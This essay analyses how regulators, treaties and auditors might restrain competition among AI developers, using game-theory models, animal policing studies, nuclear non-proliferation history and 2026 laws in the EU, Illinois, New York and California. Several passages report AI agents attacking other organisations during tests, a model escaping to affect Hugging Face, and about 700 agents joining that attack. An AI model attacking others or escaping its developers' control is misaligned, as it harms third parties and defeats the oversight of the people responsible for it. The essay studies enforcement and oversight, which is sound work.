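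In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023) examined skeletal records of 3,539 people for head injuries and weapon wounds. Violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when the first cities and weak early states appeared. It fell until about 1500 BCE, as states acquired law codes, courts and officials, then increased as some states collapsed and empires expanded. Baten and colleagues found little sign that drought, population or new military technology explained the fall, but they do not claim that stronger states caused it.

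Killing among a state's own members has tended to fall where the state became capable and its people accepted it. A new or failing state may bring no such benefit. The criticism refutes only the broader claim that life without a state is always very violent. The Hadza of Tanzania, for example, had a homicide rate of only 6.6 per 100,000, about the same as in the United States today.

### Where central enforcement comes from

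Hobbes explains why people would want a common power, but people who cannot trust one another to keep a truce will also struggle to found a government by agreement. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed in 1970 that the first states grew out of conquest. His examples included farming villages in the valleys of coastal Peru, surrounded by desert, mountains and sea. As the population grew, villages fought over land. The losers had nowhere to go, so they stayed and paid tribute to the winners, who came to rule ever larger territories.

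Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, argues that war continued to shape states because societies whose institutions held large numbers of people together tended to defeat divided ones, and the winners' institutions spread. This between-group selection requires rival groups. It could favour a country that controlled its own AI developers, but it could not favour a worldwide enforcer, because humanity as a whole has no rival.

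Small societies can restrain their strongest members without a ruler. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how foragers join together against anyone who tries to dominate them. They mock or shun a bully, and in extreme cases they kill him. The group sometimes asks one of the bully's relatives to carry out the killing, so that his family will not take revenge on someone outside it. Having one person punish on behalf of the group is a small step towards a central enforcer.

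But the same coalitions stop anyone from holding that role permanently. The Works in Progress article links this to high homicide rates among foragers, who have no judge to settle their disputes. Of 148 lethal attacks in modern forager societies, 55 per cent involved one killer and one victim. Levelling coalitions therefore seem to be better at controlling bullies than at controlling private quarrels.

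### Punishment by individuals or by a paid institution

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) models the choice between punishing in person and paying for an institution to do it. Players in groups of five can each contribute 1 unit to a joint project, which triples the contribution and divides it among the other four players. If everyone contributes, each gains 2 units overall, but any player would save a unit by contributing nothing.

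In peer punishment, a player pays 0.7 after the game to fine a free rider 0.7. In pool punishment, players pay 0.7 into a fund before the game, and each payment adds 0.7 to the fine for every free rider. The fund costs the same even if nobody breaks the rules, so a group of five who all contribute and pay into it gain only 1.3 each.

The fund's advantage is that everyone can see who has paid. Suppose four players pay and the fifth contributes to the project but not to the fund. This second-order free rider gains 2 while the others gain 1.3. If the fund also punishes people who do not pay for it, the fifth player is fined 2.8 and ends up losing 0.8. Peer punishers cannot easily punish second-order free riders, because when everyone contributes to the project, nobody can tell who would have punished a cheat.

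In the simulations, players mostly copied whoever earned more. Without a penalty for failing to support punishment, peer punishment prevailed, but cooperation repeatedly broke down as second-order free riders became common. With such a penalty, pool punishment took over and remained stable, although it lowered average income. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013) tested the prediction with human players in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*. These players also moved towards pool punishment when the fund could be used to penalise those who did not pay into it.

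Both kinds of punishment emerged in the model only because players could stay out of the project and earn a guaranteed 1 unit. When everyone had to take part, free riders took over permanently. The model therefore describes a fishing or irrigation association that people choose to join better than a state they are born into. It also omits how members set up the fund and who controls the people who run it.

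### What an enforcer needs

An enforcer needs more force than any member or any alliance of members likely to resist it because, as Hobbes argued, the weak can defeat the strong by combining. England's example suggests that the enforcer's force can still be small if no private army rivals it.

An enforcer also needs a steady income that its members cannot withhold, because it has to pay its staff before anyone commits an offence. States get this income from compulsory taxes, which also pay for the police in the Swiss cantons discussed earlier. An enforcer that relied on voluntary payments could lose its income as soon as it punished a large contributor.

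Punishment also depends on knowing who the offenders are. Even a severe penalty deters weakly if nine in ten killings never bring a suspect to court, as may have been true in Amsterdam. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, the fund identifies every free rider without error, which makes enforcement look easier than it is.

An enforcer needs fewer other resources when people accept a rule, because they are more willing to obey it, pay for it and report those who break it. The Waorani of Ecuador had one of the highest known rates of violence, with 56 per cent of people dying violently. They tried truces, exchanged spouses and fled from one another, but the killing continued. Peace came after Protestant missionaries arrived and many Waorani adopted Christianity as a way to end the violence. The missionaries had no overwhelming force, but they offered a rule that each side could expect the other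 to follow.

### Peace inside and war outside

Hobbes recognised that a common power within each country still leaves the rulers with no power above them. He described kings as standing "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. He thought this did less harm than war among individuals, because rulers still protected their subjects' work. An estimated 180 million people died violently in the twentieth century, which makes his view harder to believe.

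Fighting outsiders may even have reduced violence within societies. In Baten and colleagues' sample, 6.3 per cent of skeletons from Mesopotamia had injuries, compared with 18.6 per cent from Iran. The injuries were concentrated where Mesopotamian kings recorded campaigns along their eastern borders, so the researchers think these states partly redirected violence towards outsiders. The historian Randolph Roth found that homicide among New England's colonists fell sharply between 1630 and 1800 without stronger courts or better policing. It fell as the colonists fought Native Americans and the French and developed a growing sense of racial and Protestant solidarity.

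Suppressing competition at one level can move it to the level above. A government might stop its own AI developers from racing one another, then combine their chips and researchers to race against another country.

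## Regulators and treaties as the higher-level enforcer

A government or treaty body can suppress competition among AI developers only if it covers every developer that could gain by breaking the rules, detects most breaches, imposes losses larger than the gain from a breach, and acts before the developer benefits. Honeybee workers come close to meeting all four requirements when they eat eggs laid by other workers.

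### What a fine has to outweigh

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

*pF* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the breach, *F* is the fine, and *G* is the gain from the breach. The expected penalty is *p* times *F*.

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion skips some safety tests and releases a model early. While it leads its rivals, its revenue is 20 per cent higher than usual, and half of the increase is profit. A three-month lead is worth $1.25 billion. The largest fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models is normally 3 per cent of annual turnover, here $1.5 billion. If the chance of receiving that fine is 50 per cent, the expected penalty is $750 million, so the developer can expect to profit from the breach.

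| Length of lead | Gain | Expected penalty at a 50% chance | Chance of punishment needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.42 billion | $0.75 billion | 28% |
| 3 months | $1.25 billion | $0.75 billion | 83% |
| 6 months | $2.5 billion | $0.75 billion | Even certain punishment is not enough |

These results depend heavily on how much a lead is worth. If the developer earned only 5 per cent more while ahead, a three-month lead would be worth about $310 million, and the same fine would deter the developer. If early customers stayed for years, the lead would be worth far more than the table shows. Regulators may impose less than the maximum fine, while lawsuits and lost trust can add to the developer's losses.

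A percentage fine also depends on the whole company's revenue, not just the revenue from its AI business. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, but its total revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so a 3 per cent fine would be more than $6 billion. A new developer with revenue below €500 million would face a maximum fine of €15 million, even if investors had given it billions to spend on training.

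### The European Commission

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based, but not to developers that sell nothing there. Lawyers also dispute whether it covers models that are still being tested, an important question because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked other organisations during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market,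 as happened with Hugging Face. On that interpretation, a developer could take risks with an unreleased model without breaking the rules until something went wrong.

The Commission relies largely on the companies to detect incidents. They must report serious ones, and must do so immediately according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that these reports had not given the Commission an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

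The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has set up other ways to get information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Whistleblowers could reveal breaches that a developer knows about and hides, but not incidents that nobody at the company has noticed.

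Restricting access could be a stronger penalty than a fine. If the developer in the example earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it about $5 billion in profit, more than three times the maximum fine. But a restriction would also deprive European customers of the models, so developers may doubt that the Commission would use this power except in a serious case.

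Enforcement had not gone beyond requests for information by early December 2026, as far as public reports show. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received them. On 6 November, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) called the AI Office's inquiries an investigation, but in November Virkkunen described opening investigations as a possible later step.

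The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, suggests that penalties could take years. Since April 2023 it has opened more than a dozen proceedings and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but it has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million. The Commission began investigating Meta in 2024 but did not reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements until December 2026.

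The Commission replies that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. It recently closed another case after Meta promised changes. Such promises can improve a service that keeps operating, but they would come too late if a developer had already used a three-month lead to win customers or released a dangerous model that others could copy. The prospect of a fine two years later could still deter a developer, but the fine could not undo the release.

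### Illinois, New York and the White House accord

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers will have to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They will also have to send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Commission may be unable to reach such internal use until a model escapes.

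SB 315 requires annual independent audits, unlike the laws in California and New York (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits do not begin until 2028. The 72-hour deadline should speed up reports of known incidents, but it cannot help when a developer misses an incident, as OpenAI at first missed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

SB 315's penalties are much weaker than its disclosure rules. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Even if punishment were certain, the state would have to prove more than 400 violations for the penalties to cancel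 the $1.25 billion gain from a three-month lead.

New York's RAISE Act has the same maximum penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment reduced them from $10 million and $30 million to bring the law closer to California's. The amendment also limited the heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a well-funded company with lower revenue could avoid them. The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

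A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under the RAISE Act, a power that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies as a difference from California's law. This could let the state respond to new risks without waiting for legislators. Neither New York nor Illinois has had anything to enforce yet, because their laws do not take effect until January 2027.

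The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on promises. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. A company that breaks the accord may lose public trust or the administration's goodwill, but it faces no legal penalty.

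| Arrangement | Covers every relevant developer | Detects breaches | Imposes losses above the gain | Acts before the gain arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Only those that offer models in the EU, with a dispute over testing | Partly, mostly through company reports | For short leads, or by closing the market | Not so far |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers within the state's reach | Reports from 2027, audits from 2028 | No, unless violations number in the hundreds | Untested |
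| RAISE Act | Developers with models in New York, with lighter duties for some | Reports from 2027 | No, unless violations number in the hundreds | Untested |
| White House accord | Six signatories, none of them Chinese | Outside auditors | No legal penalty | No power to act |

Of the four, only the Commission already has penalties large enough to affect a leading developer's decision. The American arrangements could still make careless work more visible to customers, insurers and legislators. That could lead to stronger penalties later, but visibility alone does not remove the reward for speed.

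### Whether control requires a single world authority

A country that restrains its own developers may lose ground to countries that do not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which traits people value, perhaps including consciousness, become a competitive disadvantage. A society could tax or restrict those who gave up these traits, but if it acted alone, less restrictive societies would outgrow it.

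Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could control such evolution. He meant a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, and it could include many different groups as long as none could escape its control.

The argument explains why an outside rival can undermine restraint, but it does not show that a singleton would choose wisely. Restraining AI developers is also a smaller task than directing all future evolution. The countries that host the leading developers and make the chips could restrain them without agreeing on everything else.

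In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent competition from producing a future that almost nobody would have chosen. The first is a world government, which could ban even practices that give their users an economic or military advantage. The second is strong multilateral coordination, in which states enforce an agreement among themselves. The third is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore more competitive rivals because they could not conquer it.

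Evolutionary history offers mixed evidence on whether a world government will form. As Assadi points out, the largest units of organisation have grown, from single cells to animal societies and from bands of foragers to superpowers. Extending that trend would lead to a world state. But no organism has ever included all of life, except perhaps when life began, and no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government might also arise by conquest, or collapse after forming.

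Assadi's example of coordination without a ruler is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for starting positions. Each fisher then moved one spot a day, and the fishers did their own monitoring. Everyone had a turn at the best places, which equalised their gains, somewhat as fair meiosis equalises genes' chances of being passed on. AI developers have no similar way to take turns, because the company that leads this year may use its profits to stay ahead next year.

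Two further obstacles are that states may hide information about their strength and that no court can force them to keep a promise. Assadi suggests that cryptographic methods might one day let a state prove one fact without revealing other secrets. Applied to AI, such a method might show that a data centre was obeying a limit without exposing its work. It would only detect violations, so other states would still need a way to penalise them.

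A defensive advantage would help less with AI accidents, because a country that no one could invade might still suffer from a pandemic or cyberattack that began with a careless developer abroad.

If competition is bound to shape the future whenever all three conditions fail, the chance that it will do so is at least the chance that all three fail. If each condition has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 12.5 per cent. For that figure to be below 1 per cent, with equal chances for each condition, each chance would have to be under about 22 per cent. Assadi does not defend particular probabilities. The calculation shows only that dismissing the danger requires considerable confidence in at least one of the conditions.

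### An inspectorate and a treaty for AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes institutions based on those for nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear power. An International AI Agency would share the benefits of AI and check that each country regulated its frontier developers properly.

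The second institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would penalize countries without regulation certified by the AI agency by barring them from importing advanced chips. It would be modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and random audits would check that it was where its owner claimed. Inspectors might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a late response could mean that a chip was being used for a secret training run.

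Belfield thinks AI may be easier to control than nuclear material in one respect. Each product that the main nuclear export group controls has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. Frontier training also needs large, visible data centres. But Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less useful if developers could train powerful models with far less compute or spread the work over many small sites. Algorithmic progress is already reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

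Nuclear enforcement has sometimes failed to detect violations and sometimes failed to punish them. Iraq joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but in the 1980s it ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained stronger inspection powers, though only in countries that agreed to them. In 2002 an exile group exposed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz, much as the press has informed EU regulators about some AI incidents.

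In North Korea's case, detection worked better than punishment. Inspectors found in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, but it still announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA could report a breach but had to leave sanctions or force to governments. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which no inspectorate could have done.

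The overall outcome is better than these cases might suggest. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea is the only country to have joined, left and built a bomb. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many never wanted them or relied on an ally that had them.

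An AI treaty would have to act much faster. Fourteen years passed between the discovery in North Korea and the country's first nuclear test, whereas a few months could decide which AI developer leads. Denying chips could work faster than a fine, since it would prevent future training. But it would hardly work against countries that make or control the chips, so the United States could enforce the treaty against others more easily than they could enforce it against the United States.

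China's dependence on foreign chips may also fall. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the advanced Nvidia chips they could buy under licence, because they were building their own supply. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, a chip agreement could work for some years. But the US already restricts those chips to preserve its lead, so China would need a reason to believe that accepting inspections would earn it access.

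### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before travelling to China for the November summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said its aims included sharing good practice for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

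Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The dialogue does not appear to have held a formal session by early December. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise concerns their armed forces, so even if both governments keep it, companies remain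 free to compete on speed.

The two presidents also disagreed in public about going further (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi called for the countries to coordinate on preventing AI risks, while Trump said the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation". An incident channel could still prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would help them detect some accidents, but it wouldn't give either country a way to punish the other's developers.

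### One enforcer or several

The case for one strong enforcer is clearest when a developer gains from breaking a rule only because its rivals obey it. A single authority could cover all developers and apply the same penalty to each. It could also stop countries from weakening their rules to help their own companies. Bessent argued that American developers had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and this reasoning makes it difficult for one country to restrain its developers alone.

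Regulators in several jurisdictions are more likely to detect a breach than a single regulator. If three regulators each had an independent 40 per cent chance of finding a breach, the chance that at least one found it would be 78 per cent. The advantage shrinks if they all depend on the same company's reports, as they largely do now. If one regulator is slow, another can act, and a mistaken rule in one place need not stop useful work everywhere. A world authority's mistakes would be harder to escape, and harder to identify without other regulators' results for comparison.

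Separate jurisdictions can also create a common standard without sharing a government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as the rest of the country. Illinois copied much from the other two and added audits. But New York cut its penalties to match California more closely, so making state laws more similar can also weaken them. Developers may also move to places with laxer rules, although they gain less by moving if a law applies based on where they sell their models.

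Several large markets with similar standards may therefore be enough to enforce rules on testing and reporting, provided that their penalties are much higher than those in Illinois and New York. These markets are less likely to restrain a race between the United States and China, because neither country needs the other's permission to train models at home. Restraining that race would require at least an agreement between the two governments, with mutually trusted inspections and a penalty that neither could ignore.

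## Who polices the enforcer

Regulators, inspectors and auditors have interests of their own, so how well a rule restrains AI developers depends partly on what its enforcers gain by enforcing it. Enforcers need not be benevolent, since workers in insect colonies police one another when doing so helps spread their own genes.

### Policing out of self-interest

Honeybee workers eat one another's eggs because the queen's sons are up to twice as closely related to them as other workers' sons are when the queen mates with many males. If she mates only once, other workers' sons are the closer relatives. Policing should therefore change when the workers' interests change. Foster and Ratnieks seemed to confirm this in 2000, when they reported that Saxon wasp workers policed mainly in colonies whose queen had mated with several males. But Bonckaert and colleagues found in 2011 that a colony's stage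 of development explained the pattern better. The honeybee is a clearer case, since its workers stop policing once the colony has lost its queen.

Public enforcers may be similarly selective. A government that wants its own companies to lead in AI has a reason to punish foreign developers and overlook the same breach at home.

### Who pays for enforcement

Second-order free riders, who leave the cost of enforcement to others, can prevent enforcement. Suppose an inspection costs $100 million and saves each of ten developers $30 million by preventing an accident. The inspection would save them $300 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $70 million, so each waits for another to pay.

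Cheaper enforcement would solve the problem, because a single developer would gain by paying for the inspection if it cost less than $30 million. Egg-eating similarly takes little effort, because workers come across eggs as they move around the nest and the eggs cannot fight back.

A private reward could also cover the loss. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays some whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Such rewards attract enforcers, but they also encourage weak accusations.

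The group could also leave enforcement to a member that can do it more easily or has more to gain, as some monkey groups do.

### Macaques that break up fights

Krakauer, Page and Flack (2011), in *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems*, studied a captive group of pigtailed macaques with 48 mature members. The monkeys intervened in conflicts either by pacifying, which meant calming one agitated animal, or by policing, which meant stepping into a fight and confronting all the participants impartially.

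Three males specialised in policing. They made 39 per cent of the 477 policing interventions but only 10 per cent of the 304 pacifying ones. The other adults showed no preference between the two.

The three males were also unusually powerful. The researchers measured power by how widely the group agreed that an animal could win fights by force, and these males scored about 8, 9 and 24 times the average of the rest. Other monkeys therefore rarely retaliated against them. One of the three policed 104 times without any aggression in response.

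Krakauer and colleagues also modelled aggression as an infection that spreads between animals. Pacifying reduces fighting gradually, so a group needs many pacifiers to reduce it greatly. Policing almost eliminates fights once there are enough police, but below that threshold the peaceful state is unstable and fighting persists. The threshold is lower when fights last longer and when police reach them faster.

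This explains why a few police can be enough, and why losing one or two could push a group into chronic conflict. In other versions of the model, peaceful animals can become police. If they never stopped policing, it could spread through the whole group. That would be wasteful where policing is time-consuming or risky, as inspecting an AI company would be.

The evidence comes from one captive group, and the model assumes that police only stop fights. The study shows why powerful males can police at little risk, but not what prevents them from using that power for their own benefit.

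### Enforcers that cheat

Eldakar and Wilson, in *Selfishness as Second-Order Altruism* (2008), modelled individuals that cheat cooperators while punishing other cheats. In a hypothetical example of how this could benefit them, cooperating yields 2 units and cheating yields 3, while punishing others subtracts 0.5 and being punished subtracts 2.

| Behaviour | Earnings | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
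| Cooperates and leaves punishment to others | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cooperates and punishes cheats | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cheats and leaves punishment to others | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheats and punishes other cheats | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The corrupt enforcer does best because nobody punishes it and its gains from cheating compensate for the work of enforcement. The honest enforcer does worse than a cooperator that never punishes anyone, which is the second-order free-riding problem again.

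Corrupt enforcers cannot take over completely, because they need cooperators to exploit. In Eldakar and Wilson's model, corrupt enforcers and cooperators coexist. The group can be better off than it would be with no enforcement, though worse off than if someone else bore the burden of honest enforcement. Similarly, in the tree wasp, some workers that eat other workers' eggs also lay their own.

Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán, in *Power and Corruption* (2011), added differences in power. They found that cooperation could persist if punishers were powerful enough to escape punishment and used that power to cheat. In the example above, a corrupt enforcer punished like other cheats would end up with only 0.5. Nobody would then gain by being corrupt, but the group would again have to find someone willing to accept a loss in order to punish others.

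A leading AI developer could be this kind of enforcer if it helped write strict rules for released models while taking the same risks with models it used internally. A government could be one too if it restrained private developers but exempted its own military projects. Rivals might still accept such an enforcer if the alternative were a race without rules.

### The stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) how a self-interested ruler might still protect his subjects. A roving bandit takes everything he can and moves on, so people have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and drives off other thieves does better by taking only part of what people produce each year. He also gains by keeping the peace, because his subjects then produce more for him to tax.

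Suppose people would produce 100 units without a tax, and output falls by one unit for each percentage point of tax. The bandit collects the most, 25 units, at a rate of 50 per cent. At 90 per cent, output would be only 10 units and he would collect 9. If he also owned a fifth of what people kept after tax, his best rate would fall to 37.5 per cent, because he would lose more from lower output.

Olson added that a ruler who expects to lose power soon has less reason to limit what they take, and may behave like a roving bandit again. Like a ruler who expects to stay in power, an AI regulator funded by licence fees would want the industry to survive and prosper. But this funding would give it little reason to prevent harm to people outside the industry. A government that hoped to win a short AI race might ignore even the industry's long-term interests.

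### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this can happen without bribery. In complex technical fields, regulators know less than the companies they oversee, meet with them often, and find it hard not to defer to them.

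Other groups could also capture an AI regulator. Doctors, lawyers and teachers might lobby it to protect their jobs, for instance by asking it to require that a licensed professional review an AI model's work. Ball therefore objects to giving one central agency control over so many interests. He also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

That record may be a poor guide to AI. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, and for the power to block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards. A company that supports such rules because it fears accidents would lobby in much the same way as one that supports them because it can afford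 the tests more easily than its rivals can.

### Auditors whose clients pay them

Private auditors face a more direct conflict of interest when the companies they examine choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured its effects in a two-year trial with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where such plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

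Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

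The trial provides strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change both their reports and the behaviour of the companies they audit. The researchers made several changes together, so the trial does not show which mattered most. Checking the work of someone who audits AI models would also be harder than having a second inspector measure the same chimney, because experts may disagree about how to measure whether a model could escape human control.

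### California's rules for AI auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. These would be private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending them or ending their designation for reasons such as a conflict of interest or a misleading report.

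The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a verifier to accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This prevents a company from openly paying for a favourable report. But unlike the Gujarat trial, the law does not assign verifiers to companies or pay them from a common fund, so a developer could still choose a verifier it expected to be lenient and replace one that was too strict.

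SB 813 also requires the working groups that design the rules to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Rivals have a reason to expose weaknesses in standards that favour one company, but they might all prefer standards that are easy to meet.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that the system is voluntary, so no developer has to hire a verifier before releasing a model. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Careful developers may want that evidence, but the system lets careless ones avoid an audit.

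The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must create a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

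Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from accepting one for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could apply soon after signing the report, so the hope of a job could still influence the audit.

Auditors also benefit from laws that create demand for audits or exclude unregistered competitors. BABL AI, an AI auditing firm, supported an earlier version of AB 1405, and its chief executive testified at a hearing on the bill. Its interest does not make the law bad. A business that earns money from enforcement solves part of the free-riding problem, but it may favour rules that require more auditing than is needed for safety.

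An evaluator can depend on a developer even if the developer pays it no fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on Senator McNerney's website, reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR still reported the embarrassing finding that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But an evaluator that cannot afford such work without the developer's help has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

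The framework that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's June essay would reduce this dependence. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer. They would receive its unredacted risk reports and access to its most capable models, and could publish their disagreements. But the developer would still hire the evaluator, so it would still have an incentive to choose a lenient one.

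### Private certifiers under a public licence

Ball's proposal gives developers a stronger reason to accept inspection. A government commission would license several private certifiers, which would set safety standards and audit participating developers every year. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from certain lawsuits when customers misused their models to harm others.

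The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. It would also exclude harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as an attack by an escaped internal model. OpenAI could therefore still have been sued over the attack on Hugging Face.

Developers might favour the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove protection from every developer it had certified. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier that also served careless ones.

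Suppose the legal protection is worth $500 million to a developer, and choosing a lenient certifier saves it $80 million. The threat of losing the protection outweighs the saving only if the developer thinks the certifier has more than a 16 per cent chance of losing its licence. If a certifier served most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate to do it. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct.

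He also recognises that certifiers would need to hire people from AI companies, some of whom might own shares in their former employers. Possible safeguards include making them sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff they make up.

The proposal has its own links to interested parties. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which later sponsored SB 813, although he wrote that his views were his own. He drew heavily on a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a company the system would cover. These links are a reason to examine the incentives closely, but they do not refute the argument.

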